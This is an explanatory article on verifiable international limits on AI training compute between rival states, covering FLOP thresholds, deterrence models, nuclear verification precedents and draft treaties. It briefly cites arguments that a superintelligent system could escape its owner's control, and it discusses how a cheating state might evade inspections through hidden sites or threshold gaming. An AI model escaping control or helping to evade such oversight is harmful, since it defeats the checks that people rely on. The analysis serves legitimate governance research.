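# Verifiable limits on AI computing power between states that do not trust each other

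## Computing power, frontier training and the agreement in question

A verifiable limit on computing power is a proposed form of arms control for artificial intelligence. Two or more states would agree to train the most capable AI systems only under shared rules, and each would open its large computing sites to checks by the others, so that none had to rely on trust. No states have signed such an agreement. Most proposals focus on the United States and China. Scher and Thiergart (2024), for example, say their report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, can be read as an answer to how those two governments could check each other's compliance with a bilateral deal.

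The proposals focus on computing power because it takes a great deal of it to build a frontier system, meaning one at or near the limit of what AI can do. The machines that supply this power are also bulky and expensive, and they can be counted.

### Chips, operations and training runs

Computing power, or compute, comes mainly from AI chips, which are processors that can do enormous numbers of multiplications and additions at the same time. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. A single chip is far too slow to train a frontier system, so developers use fast cables to link thousands of them into a cluster that works on one job as a single machine. A cluster can span several sites, but its chips are usually in the same data centre because signals take longer to travel between distant sites.

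FLOP (floating-point operations) measures the total arithmetic in a computing job, while FLOP/s measures how many operations a chip or cluster can do each second. Some chips are much faster than others, so analysts convert mixed stocks into H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs on the order of 10^15 FLOP/s at the numerical precision common in training, so a hundred thousand H100-equivalents come to about 10^20 FLOP/s.

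President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations and clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). A cluster at the reporting threshold, running at full speed, would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but 10^26 FLOP is still a useful example of a compute threshold, the amount above which a rule forbids, licenses or monitors an activity.

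Training produces a model. The cluster works through a vast body of text or other data, compares the model's predictions with what comes next, and adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. It repeats this thousands or millions of times over weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model, when the chips run a user's question through the fixed weights to produce an answer. One answer uses a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but there are so many answers that, according to Sastry and colleagues, inference already took most AI compute in early 2024.

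MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work stresses that most chips that run AI can also train it. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants states to limit AI by treaty and thinks that powerful AI built under present conditions would most likely kill everyone.) A hall full of AI chips is therefore not a sign of a violation. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, compares the chips to uranium centrifuges, which can make reactor fuel or bomb material depending on how long they run and how they are arranged.

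Limits on compute matter because training compute is a usable proxy for the power of general-purpose models at the frontier, though it is a poor one elsewhere. The compute used to train notable models grew about 350-million-fold in the thirteen years before Sastry and colleagues wrote, doubling roughly every six months, because developers kept finding that more compute gave better results. Researchers have fitted "scaling laws" to such runs, in which a model's average prediction error falls along a smooth power-law curve as compute, data and model size grow. The curves forecast particular skills much less reliably than they forecast that error. Narrow models can also do remarkable things with relatively little compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which surpassed people at predicting the shapes of proteins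 using less than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took.

### The bargain in its simplest form

Each state declares where its large clusters are and how many chips they hold. It also promises that no frontier training will take place outside the agreed rules. It then lets the other state check both the declaration and the promise.

An agreement could forbid training above a compute threshold outright, or permit it once a model has passed agreed safety tests. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that much of the checking is the same either way, since the inspecting side must first establish which models, data and code ran on the chips. They consider only large-scale activity, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months. This excludes small firms and home computers, but also small deployments of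 frontier models, which they concede might be dangerous too.

The literature borrows the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover is the state whose claim is being examined, and the verifier is the state or body examining it. Under a mutual agreement, each government would be both. Shavit assumes that the prover is willing to break the rules, but only if it can still appear compliant. This assumption is sensible for a rival with a reputation to keep, and it means that a good chance of detection may be enough to deter violations.

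According to Baker and colleagues, the verifier must confirm both that the prover used its declared compute as it said and that no large undeclared uses exist, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. The verifier does this by accounting for chip-hours. Suppose a state declares 100,000 H100-equivalents. Over ninety days they supply 216 million chip-hours, enough at full speed for nearly 8 × 10^26 FLOP. If the verifier can confirm what the chips were doing for 95 per cent of those hours, the remainder could have supplied at most about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, too little for a forbidden run of 10^26. If it can confirm only 85 per cent, the remainder would have been enough. The verifier therefore doesn't have to see everything, but it does have to know the total, because even a careful audit of the declared chips would miss work done on hidden capacity (chips that a state holds and has not declared).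 Unexplained chip-hours from successive periods can also add up, so the verifier cannot assess each ninety days in isolation.

### Why compute is easier to check than data or algorithms

Sastry and colleagues give the standard account of why compute suits this job. They ascribe four properties to it.

Compute is *detectable*. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips, a size Amazon has announced, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. It also needs a large building, permits and a power connection, whereas a new training algorithm needs none of these.

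Computing power is *excludable*, which means that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary. Published algorithms are not excludable, since anyone can copy them at almost no cost. In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict access to RSA encryption and failed.

Computing power is *quantifiable* because an inspector can count chips and multiply by their rated speed. Nobody has a comparable measure for the talent of a research team.

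Lastly, computing power comes from a concentrated supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, so there are few sources for a large new stock of chips.

Sastry and colleagues also rate the other ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on the same scale.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
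|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These are judgements, and the words "high" and "low" are not based on measurements. Heim and colleagues call it healthy to suspect bias, since several of the people who wrote the full paper worked at OpenAI. The later reports that repeat the case are also not fully independent. Lennart Heim and Miles Brundage helped to write Sastry and colleagues' paper and Baker and colleagues' report. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* restates the properties almost word for word and thanks Baker, Brundage and Scher for their advice.

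The ratings need some adjustment for an agreement between rivals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts the minimum detectable size at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents for sites that nobody is trying to conceal, and finds that a state trying to conceal a facility might hide one of 10,000 to 100,000. Excludability is more useful to a government dealing with its own companies than to one dealing with a foreign power. The United States can keep new chips from reaching China, but it cannot switch off the ones already there. A treaty mostly depends on each side being able to find and count the other's compute.

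The last column of the table shows why the proposals concentrate on training. A finished model is a file, and someone who steals or leaks it can copy it without trace and run it on a modest number of chips. Inspectors therefore have their best opportunity during the months of training.

### From verifiable claims to test rigs

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds AI verification systems, dates the field to 2020 in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. That year, a month before OpenAI released its language model GPT-3, researchers from OpenAI, Google, several universities and think tanks published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al.). The paper is about verifiable claims, which are statements about AI development that outsiders could test with methods from computer security, hardware and cryptography.

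In 2023, Shavit narrowed this to large training runs and the chips that carry them out, and proposed that the chips keep occasional snapshots of a model's weights for inspectors to match against training records. The design left many technical problems open, which Shavit listed as work still to be done. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart surveyed methods that might work against a well-resourced state and judged that most would need years of research first.

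Three larger assessments published in 2025 differ in how optimistic they are. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* made deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concluded that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues described six largely separate ways of checking, from security features inside chips to interviews with staff, but warned that a cheat could probably get round the technical ones until research had advanced considerably. The UN board found that experts disagreed about hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features in or attached to a chip that report or restrict what it does. Their views ranged from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to totally impossible. Such wide disagreement suggests that the experts had very little working equipment on which to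 base their estimates.

Some of that equipment began to appear in 2026. In June, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposed fitting existing data centres with network taps, which intercept the traffic between machines, and re-running parts of the recorded work to see whether the results match. Amodo is building a pilot along these lines on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) instead relies on the electric current that chips draw. Demand for such tools also grew. In a statement in late July, AI researchers said the world lacks the means to pace automated AI development and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them (Fortune, 2026).

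Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers with eight H100 chips each, inside a government-funded research institute. The institute's specialists will attack the system using a plan that Lucid does not see beforehand, and the results will be published even if they are unfavorable. That is a better test than most of the field has faced. But a cluster of 100,000 chips is more than six thousand times larger, and Lucid says that scaling up to that size is an unsolved problem and that its system is not fit for a treaty.

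### Export controls and domestic regulation

Export controls on AI chips restrict who may buy them, whereas a verified agreement would bind both sides and govern how the chips are used, whoever owns them. In October 2022 the United States barred sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI and much of the equipment for making them, and it revised the rules a year later. It did this without China's consent, which it did not need, and the controls do not limit what American companies may train.

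Each policy can still affect the other. Scher and Thiergart accept that if strong export controls and very good security around model weights preserved the American lead, the United States could govern frontier AI through its own laws without a treaty, at least for a while. Controls also keep chips in fewer countries, so an agreement needs to include fewer governments. But Sastry and colleagues report the worry that controls push China to build its own supply chain sooner, which would weaken the concentration that chip-counting depends on. Shavit, and later Baker and colleagues, hope that verification could replace some of the bans, because American officials would have less reason to refuse a sale if they could confirm how exported chips were being used.

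Domestic regulation is closer in its methods. Executive Order 14110 set a threshold and imposed duties to declare clusters and report training runs, and a treaty might well do the same. But a government that regulates companies on its own soil can send inspectors, demand records and prosecute offenders, and MIRI notes that companies are less willing than hostile states to break the law. In an agreement between states, the government itself is under suspicion. It may have hackers who can falsify what a chip reports, influence over suppliers who can tamper with the hardware, and the power to silence employees who would otherwise talk.

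An international agreement would still need domestic law, because private companies own most AI compute and a government can promise limits on their behalf only if it can make them comply. But findings from a government's own regulator would not prove compliance to other states, because a state that meant to cheat would also control those findings.

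## What verification must achieve between rivals

Low trust here means that each state expects the other to break the agreement if a violation would benefit it and would probably go undetected. Neither state has to think the other reckless, and each can count on the other to keep promises that serve its own interests. Verification can therefore work without making the two sides trust each other, but it has to make cheating not worth the risk. How hard that is depends partly on what each side would want if it could be sure the other would comply.

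### Two games that call for different amounts of proof

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. In an assurance game, each state likes mutual restraint best and races only because it fears being the only one to hold back. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in frontier AI as a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental work, is an assurance game. Both works use invented payoffs, so only the ranking of payoffs within each game matters.

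| Outcome for one state | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2.5 | 10 |
| It races alone | 3.2 | 2 |
| Both race | 1.0 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0.6 | 0 |

(Katzke and Futerman's printed table matches their description of the game only if the column player's payoff comes first, and the right-hand column follows that reading.)

Suppose a state in the assurance game believes with probability q that its rival is holding back. Restraint then yields 10q on average, while racing yields 2q + (1 − q). Restraint is the better choice once q passes 1/9, so fairly weak evidence would be enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, even a state that is certain its rival is holding back gets more from racing (3.2) than from restraint (2.5), so only the prospect of detection can hold it back.

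Whether the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma depends on how dangerous they think winning the AI race would be. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) arrives at a prisoner's dilemma by defining a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. This formula omits the danger of losing control of the technology, so slowing down for safety can only reduce a state's security in the model. Katzke and Futerman include this danger. They grant, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. But they argue that a system able to defeat a superpower would also threaten its owner if it escaped control, and that rivals might attack the project before it was finished.

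Whether a government races depends on its estimates of the risks. In the paper's example, a government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its system, and a 20 per cent chance that its rival will build one if it holds back, will race. Nobody outside a government can be sure of its estimates, so designing the checks for a prisoner's dilemma is safer. Checks good enough for that would also reassure states in an assurance game. They would not guarantee restraint in either game, since a state that expects its rival to race anyway has no reason to stop alone.

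### The deterrence condition

A state that is thinking of cheating can compare the likely result with what it would get by complying. Let G be its gain if nobody detects the violation, and L its loss if the verifier catches it in time to respond. If p is the probability of timely detection, the expected gain from cheating is (1 − p)G − pL. That is negative, and cheating doesn't pay, when

p > G / (G + L).

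A larger loss can make up for weaker inspections. With G = 10 and L = 2, the verifier needs a detection probability above 0.83, but if L rises to 30, a probability above 0.25 is enough.

Conversely, if a cheat expects no loss from being caught, even certain detection leaves it no worse off than if it had complied. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. A rival that believed this would expect L to be low, and better sensors would do little to deter it.

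False alarms also raise the detection probability needed to deter cheating, because a state that may be punished even if it complies has less reason to comply. If inspectors wrongly accuse a compliant state with probability f, and the state loses L as a result, the threshold becomes (G + fL) / (G + L). A false-alarm rate of 10 per cent would raise the threshold in the example from 0.25 to 0.325.

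Gan's payoffs correspond to G = 0.7 and L = 1.5, which gives a threshold of about 32 per cent. At that threshold, a state that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. The condition removes the motive to cheat only for a government that estimates the chance of detection as the verifier does. A verifier that also wanted protection against a rival's miscalculation would need a much higher chance of detection. In Gan's example, cutting the chance of successful cheating to 10 per cent would take about six times as much monitoring as meeting the threshold, and more than three times what either country would be willing to pay for.

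### Decisive prizes and breakout time

The condition is harder to meet when the prize is very large. With L still at 30, raising G from 10 to 100 raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.77, and a G of 1,000 raises it to 0.97, a level that no inspectorate is likely to promise.

Nuclear deterrence can work even when the stakes are high because the victim of a first strike can retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that the more destructive a nuclear war would be, the larger the prize a state would need before striking first. If the first state to build a dominant AI system could then disarm everyone else, it would have no such retaliation to fear. The dangers Katzke and Futerman describe make building such a system less attractive, since a chance of disaster lowers the expected value of G, and the chance that a rival would bomb or sabotage a secret project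 raises L. But these dangers deter only a government that believes in them.

If nobody can punish the winner afterwards, other states have to respond before it wins. Breakout time is the time a cheating state needs to turn a violation into a decisive advantage. A detection counts towards p only if the verifier notices the violation and its government can act within the breakout time. An inspectorate certain to find every violation, but only after a year, would have a p of zero against an eight-month breakout. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, says that a regime which finds a forbidden run only after the model has been trained and copied "provides information, not a warning". *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that quick detection also keeps a cheat from building up a large lead, which makes G smaller.

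The time available to detect cheating may shrink while an agreement is in force. In Gan's model, a country six months behind takes twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped, because it has been getting about four-fifths of its progress by absorbing the leader's advances, and there is less to absorb as the gap closes. Because the model also assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, a secret programme that started a year into the pause would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that started after two years would catch up in 5.7. A system that takes ten months to detect cheating would therefore be fast enough if the cheating began on the first day, but too slow if it began a year later. A verifier that checked chip-hour records every ninety days could use up about half of the 5.7 months before its first check.

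Gan calculates that the two countries would stop finding adequate monitoring worth its cost after 18.9 months, or after 31.8 months if it cost half as much. These figures come from invented payoffs and a scenario, so they are not forecasts. In the model, overtaking the paused leader is also decisive, even though the leader still reaches the final milestone first if it restarts on schedule. The mechanism is more persuasive than the figures, since a pause in training that lets chip stocks grow gives each side less and less time to react.

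### Why arms control is rare

States could make detection of cheating nearly certain by letting inspectors go anywhere. They seldom do because, as Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, access that proves compliance also reveals other military information, such as where a base is vulnerable or how few shells are in a depot. The inspecting side can use this information in a war or an arms race.

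In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal must therefore meet two requirements. Inspections must reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. If deterring cheating takes more openness than is safe, no deal is possible, even though both states would be better off with one. Without this conflict, the model always allows a deal, however tempting it is to cheat. So they think fear of cheating does not fully explain arms races, since inspections could resolve that fear if they were harmless.

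Iraq is their starkest case of inspections threatening the government being inspected. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The security office that had concealed the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was encouraging plots to overthrow him and had placed spies in inspection teams, so inspections thorough enough to prove that the weapons were gone would have helped the plotters find him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

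Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which spies could count in the dockyards. They failed to agree on limits for armies and aircraft, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how far its stocks of war material had run down.

The talks that led to the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had a better outcome. American negotiators first proposed inspections of any site at any time, but Washington then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. The two sides later agreed on narrower inspections. At a missile factory, these included a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving the site without revealing the design of permitted ones.

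Coe and Vaynman say the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure does not measure what share of failed negotiations had this cause, and other scholars put more of the blame on domestic politics. Still, the three cases show the same problem in very different settings.

AI looks like a hard case. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe sorted technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and by how deeply armed forces and the economy depend on them. *Dual Use Deception*, a summary from CISAC, a Stanford research centre, reports that they place large, general-purpose AI models, known as foundation models, in a "dead zone" for arms control. According to Daley, an inspector at a large computing site might learn how fast the country could mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are, which buildings serve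 its intelligence agencies and how a leading laboratory organises its work.

Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely, but argue that a superintelligence project would be much easier to separate from civilian work and that no economy would depend on it before it existed. States could also keep the training clusters away from the chips that run military systems. This argument is reasonable as long as frontier training needs enormous, concentrated clusters. They concede that it would weaken if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with far less compute. They also understate the difficulty, raised by MIRI, that most chips that run AI can also train it.

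Another reply, from Harack (2026) in *AI Verification*, is that software can examine secret data and retain only the verdict, which a human inspector can't do. Both sides can read the code beforehand and confirm that it does only this. Harack adds that existing commercial tools of this kind were not built to resist a determined attack by the United States or China.

Daley doubts that better technology will solve the problem, because the analysis that finds a forbidden run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking reports. A state that fears this will restrict the information it shares. The other side then becomes less certain of compliance, and opponents of the agreement within that state can demand more access, which increases the fear of spying.

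How much doubt to accept is also a political choice. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists did not choose either number. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, which most needed inspection.

Coe and Vaynman's argument leaves room for verification, but mostly through checks like the missile sensor, which reveal the answer to one question and little else. They also suggest neutral inspectors, if each side believes the other has not infiltrated them, and better monitoring from outside. Satellites made some Cold War limits possible without inspections, and they can find a data centre, but they cannot show what its chips are computing.

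### The nuclear record

Some intrusive agreements did come into force. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examined how well the checks worked in three groups of these agreements.

| Agreements | What the checks covered | Strongest system | Weaker systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation | Uranium and plutonium; later, suspected secret sites as well | Safeguards with an Additional Protocol: no known major failure | Basic safeguards missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria |
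| US–Soviet and US–Russian limits | Missiles, bombers and deployed warheads | INF, START I and New START: no known major failure | Treaties with little more than satellites led to disputed accusations |
| Test bans | Shock waves and airborne particles from explosions | A network of about 300 stations: caught all six known North Korean tests | Before the network, a suspected test in 1979 remained unexplained |

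Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) rely mostly on simple methods. They compare a state's accounts of its nuclear material with what they can count and weigh, and they use seals and cameras to show that nobody has touched it between visits. The IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material. It bases the interval between inspections (typically one, three or twelve months) on how quickly a state could make a weapon from the material, which is the idea behind breakout time. Critics say that modern enrichment has made the intervals too long.

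As far as anyone knows, no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under these comprehensive safeguards. The states that wanted a bomb built secret facilities instead. Iraq ran part of its programme in buildings next to ones that inspectors were visiting, and outsiders learned how far it had got only after the 1991 Gulf War. The designers of the original system had assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report secret sites. After Iraq, governments negotiated Additional Protocols, which let the IAEA follow up suspicions almost anywhere in a country. The IAEA still relies on intelligence agencies' tips to know where to look.

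"No known major failure" is weaker evidence than it sounds, because few states have put the strongest systems to the test and the public would not know about a violation that stayed secret. In 2021, the IAEA also had yet to rule out undeclared activity in 60 of the 132 states with Additional Protocols in force. And if Coe and Vaynman are right, governments mostly signed the agreements they could check safely, so these agreements would have a good record even if most arms control were impossible.

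Even when a state detects a violation, the agreement may not survive. Twenty-six years after the INF Treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of secretly developing a banned missile, and later withdrew from the treaty.

Baker's record stops in early 2023, and arms control between the two largest nuclear powers has since weakened further. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, recounts that Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency measures in February 2023, after the parties had already abandoned the INF, Open Skies and Conventional Forces in Europe treaties. New START's term ended in February 2026. IAEA safeguards and the test-monitoring network rest on separate agreements. Even a good inspection system lasts only as long as each state keeps admitting inspectors, although a sudden refusal at least serves as a warning.

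Baker concludes that the main foreseeable obstacles to verifying limits on AI would be ones that nuclear negotiators overcame, if researchers develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and if states set up a modest system early that they can strengthen later. The strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. AI and nuclear verification both also involve dual-use equipment, commercial secrets and well-resourced states with reasons to cheat.

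The physical comparison with nuclear material is less encouraging. Uranium and plutonium are rare and radioactive, and inspectors can pick up unexplained particles by wiping a surface with a cloth. A finished training run leaves no such residue in a building. Daley adds that some nuclear agreements depended on each side accepting that it was vulnerable to the other. A state that hopes for a lasting monopoly on advanced AI has no comparable reason to stop.

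### Two claims to prove and six ways to check them

Verifying limits on compute requires both checking declarations and finding what is undeclared, a distinction that caused problems for the early IAEA. Baker and colleagues divide each task in two. For declared work, verifiers must confirm that a model was produced as the prover says and, separately, that it has the properties the rules require, such as a passing score on a safety test. For undeclared work, they must detect unexplained computing at known data centres and find hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

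A state that cheats will choose the method least likely to be detected. Suppose the verifier would catch 95 per cent of false declarations but only 20 per cent of hidden sites. With G = 10 and L = 30, the threshold is 25 per cent, so a hidden site is still worth trying, and the audit of declared chips does not prevent cheating.

Each of their six layers of checks is meant to cover all four tasks if states implement it fully.

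| Layer | What it contributes | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Flawed designs or untrustworthy suppliers |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides copy the traffic between chips | The analysis is unsolved, and the best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Measurements such as power use show whether the declared work adds up | Unsolved technical problems; needs separate trusted computers |
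| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | The accomplices are few or loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistent answers expose a false account | The accomplices lie well |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted communications reveal violations | Other countries cannot easily confirm the findings |

Verification should have six layers because any of them may fail. If each had only a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation, and their failures were unrelated, the six together would detect it with a probability of 0.88, enough to deter even when L is only 2. If the three technical layers were worthless, the other three would still give a probability of 0.66, which is ample when L is 30 but too low when L is 2.

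The weak point in this sum is its assumption that the layers fail independently. Baker and colleagues call them "largely independent", which seems fair for a chip's records and an informant, but less convincing for layers that a cheat could defeat in the same way. If only a small, loyal team knew about the cheating, whistleblower programmes and interviews would both reveal little. An intelligence service that can corrupt a chip supplier may also be able to corrupt the maker of the taps. Taps and sensors record nothing at a site where nobody has installed them, so the search for hidden chips depends heavily on people and intelligence, unless chips leave the factory with monitoring already attached.

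The layers also work at different speeds. A power sensor could in principle flag a discrepancy on the day it occurs, but people may take much longer to reveal one. Iraq kept most of its biological weapons programme hidden for years after the Gulf War, until Saddam's son-in-law defected. If breakout took several months, a discovery that slow would come too late.

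## What a compute limit would forbid

The obvious limit is a cap on the number of operations in any one training run. Negotiators could also limit how fast a cluster runs, how many chips a state holds, or what work certain chips may do. Each kind of limit would require the verifier to observe something different.

| Limit | What it forbids | What the verifier must observe |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per training run | Putting more than a set total of operations into one model | Which chips worked on the model, for how long and how hard, and what weights they started from |
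| Cluster speed | Linking chips whose combined speed exceeds a set FLOP/s | The number and type of chips at a site, and the cables between them |
| Chips held | Owning more than a set stock | Every chip the state has, makes, buys or scraps |
| Licence above a threshold | Starting a large run without approval, or breaking its conditions | The same as for a FLOP cap, plus the conditions, such as approved code or test results |
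| Inference only | Training on chips set aside for running finished models | That the weights stay the same, or that slow connections make training impractical |

A FLOP total builds up over weeks or months, so an inspector cannot read it off the hardware in one visit. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two ways to estimate it, to help companies tell whether the strictest rules of the EU's AI Act cover their models. A company can multiply the number of chips by their rated speed, the running time in seconds and the utilisation (the share of the rated speed that the chips achieve). For a standard large language model, it can instead multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text and by six.

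A verifier could compare the model a state declares with the records of the cluster that trained it. Suppose a state declares a model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens. Training it takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, or 26 days on 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. If the cluster's records show 60 days of work at that rate, more than half of the work needs another explanation.

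A speed cap is easier to check, because inspectors can count chips and trace cables without seeing any software, but it is hard to decide which chips belong to one cluster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that Executive Order 14110's reporting rule covered only clusters with networking above 100 gigabits per second. Without such a threshold, a rule might treat all of a country's chips as a single cluster, but the threshold gives a state that wants to cheat a reason to keep its networking speed just below it. A slow cluster can also reach any FLOP total if it runs for long enough, so a speed cap works best alongside a FLOP cap.

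A cap on the chips a state may hold requires the most complete count of chips but the least intrusive inspections, since inspectors would not have to know what the chips were computing. It also sets a minimum breakout time. But it restricts weather forecasting or medical research on those chips as much as it restricts frontier training.

A rule that allowed inference but not training would let a state keep many more chips in use. Training with 2025 algorithms needs much more bandwidth between chips than inference does, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI. Connecting chips with slow cables could therefore allow them to run a model but not train one, at least until someone found a training method that needed less communication.

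### A thousandfold disagreement

Besides the MIRI draft, three proposals from 2025 specify numerical limits: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. *How to Catch a GPU* compares their thresholds.

| | MIRI draft | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
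| Ban: FLOP per training run | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^27 |
| Ban: FLOP of further training on an existing model | 10^23 | – | – | – |
| Ban: cluster speed, FLOP/s | – | – | 10^19 | 10^20 |
| Licence or monitoring: FLOP per run | 10^22 | – | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Licence or monitoring: cluster speed | 16 H100s | – | 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

Most of the gap comes from where each proposal sets its threshold relative to the frontier, meaning the largest models of the day. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) distinguish thresholds above, at and below the frontier. A threshold above it covers only models with abilities nobody has seen yet, and may miss dangerous ones. A threshold below it adds a margin of safety, but burdens developers whose models turn out to be harmless. In 2024 they put the range just above the frontier at 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP and the range just below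 it at 10^24 to 10^25. The bans at 10^27 are at the top of this scale, and the MIRI draft's limit is at the bottom.

Otherwise the schemes look alike. Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre and the MIRI draft all ban training runs above a certain size and require permission for runs down to a hundredth of that size. But the MIRI draft's ban starts at a tenth of the size at which the other two start requiring permission. Scher and colleagues chose this low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because they think setting the limit too high could lead to human extinction. They also wanted a margin for better algorithms, which let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Their ban would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 existing models exceeded the limit.

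The low figure makes the verifier's job harder. At 40 per cent utilisation, an H100 delivers about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, which gives these training times:

| Chips | Target | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10^22 FLOP | 18 days |
| 16 | 10^24 FLOP | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 10^24 FLOP | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10^25 FLOP | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 10^27 FLOP | 290 days |

A state with 10,000 hidden H100s would need almost eight years to exceed a limit of 10^27 floating-point operations, but less than three days to exceed a limit of 10^24. Inspectors could concentrate on finding very large sites under the higher limit, but under the lower one they would have to find sites of a thousand chips or fewer, well below the size that outside observers can reliably detect.

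By the same arithmetic, Miotti and colleagues' proposal is stricter than its headline figure of 10^27 FLOP. Its speed cap of 10^19 FLOP/s allows a cluster of about 10,000 H100s, which could do only 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. Reaching 10^27 would take nearly eight years, longer than a developer is likely to wait. Aguirre's speed cap is ten times higher, so a cluster at that limit could reach the same FLOP ban in about 290 days.

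### The MIRI draft agreement

The MIRI draft is the most detailed of the four, with articles, definitions and commentary. Its purpose is to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while leaving existing AI in use. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, and either could veto its decisions. A technical body under the council would run the inspections.

Anyone could train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer would first have to show the technical body all its code and training data and estimate the run's FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an agreed list. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the model and order a pause if its abilities looked worrying. Runs above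 10^24 would be illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

The draft combines these FLOP limits with a limit on unmonitored hardware. Any cluster faster than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on a job. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would need monitoring, but two would not. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the limit by accident. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Their times are shorter than those in the table above because they assume 50 per cent utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

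The council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. Otherwise a state might build up a large stock while complying, then leave the agreement and train a forbidden model quickly.

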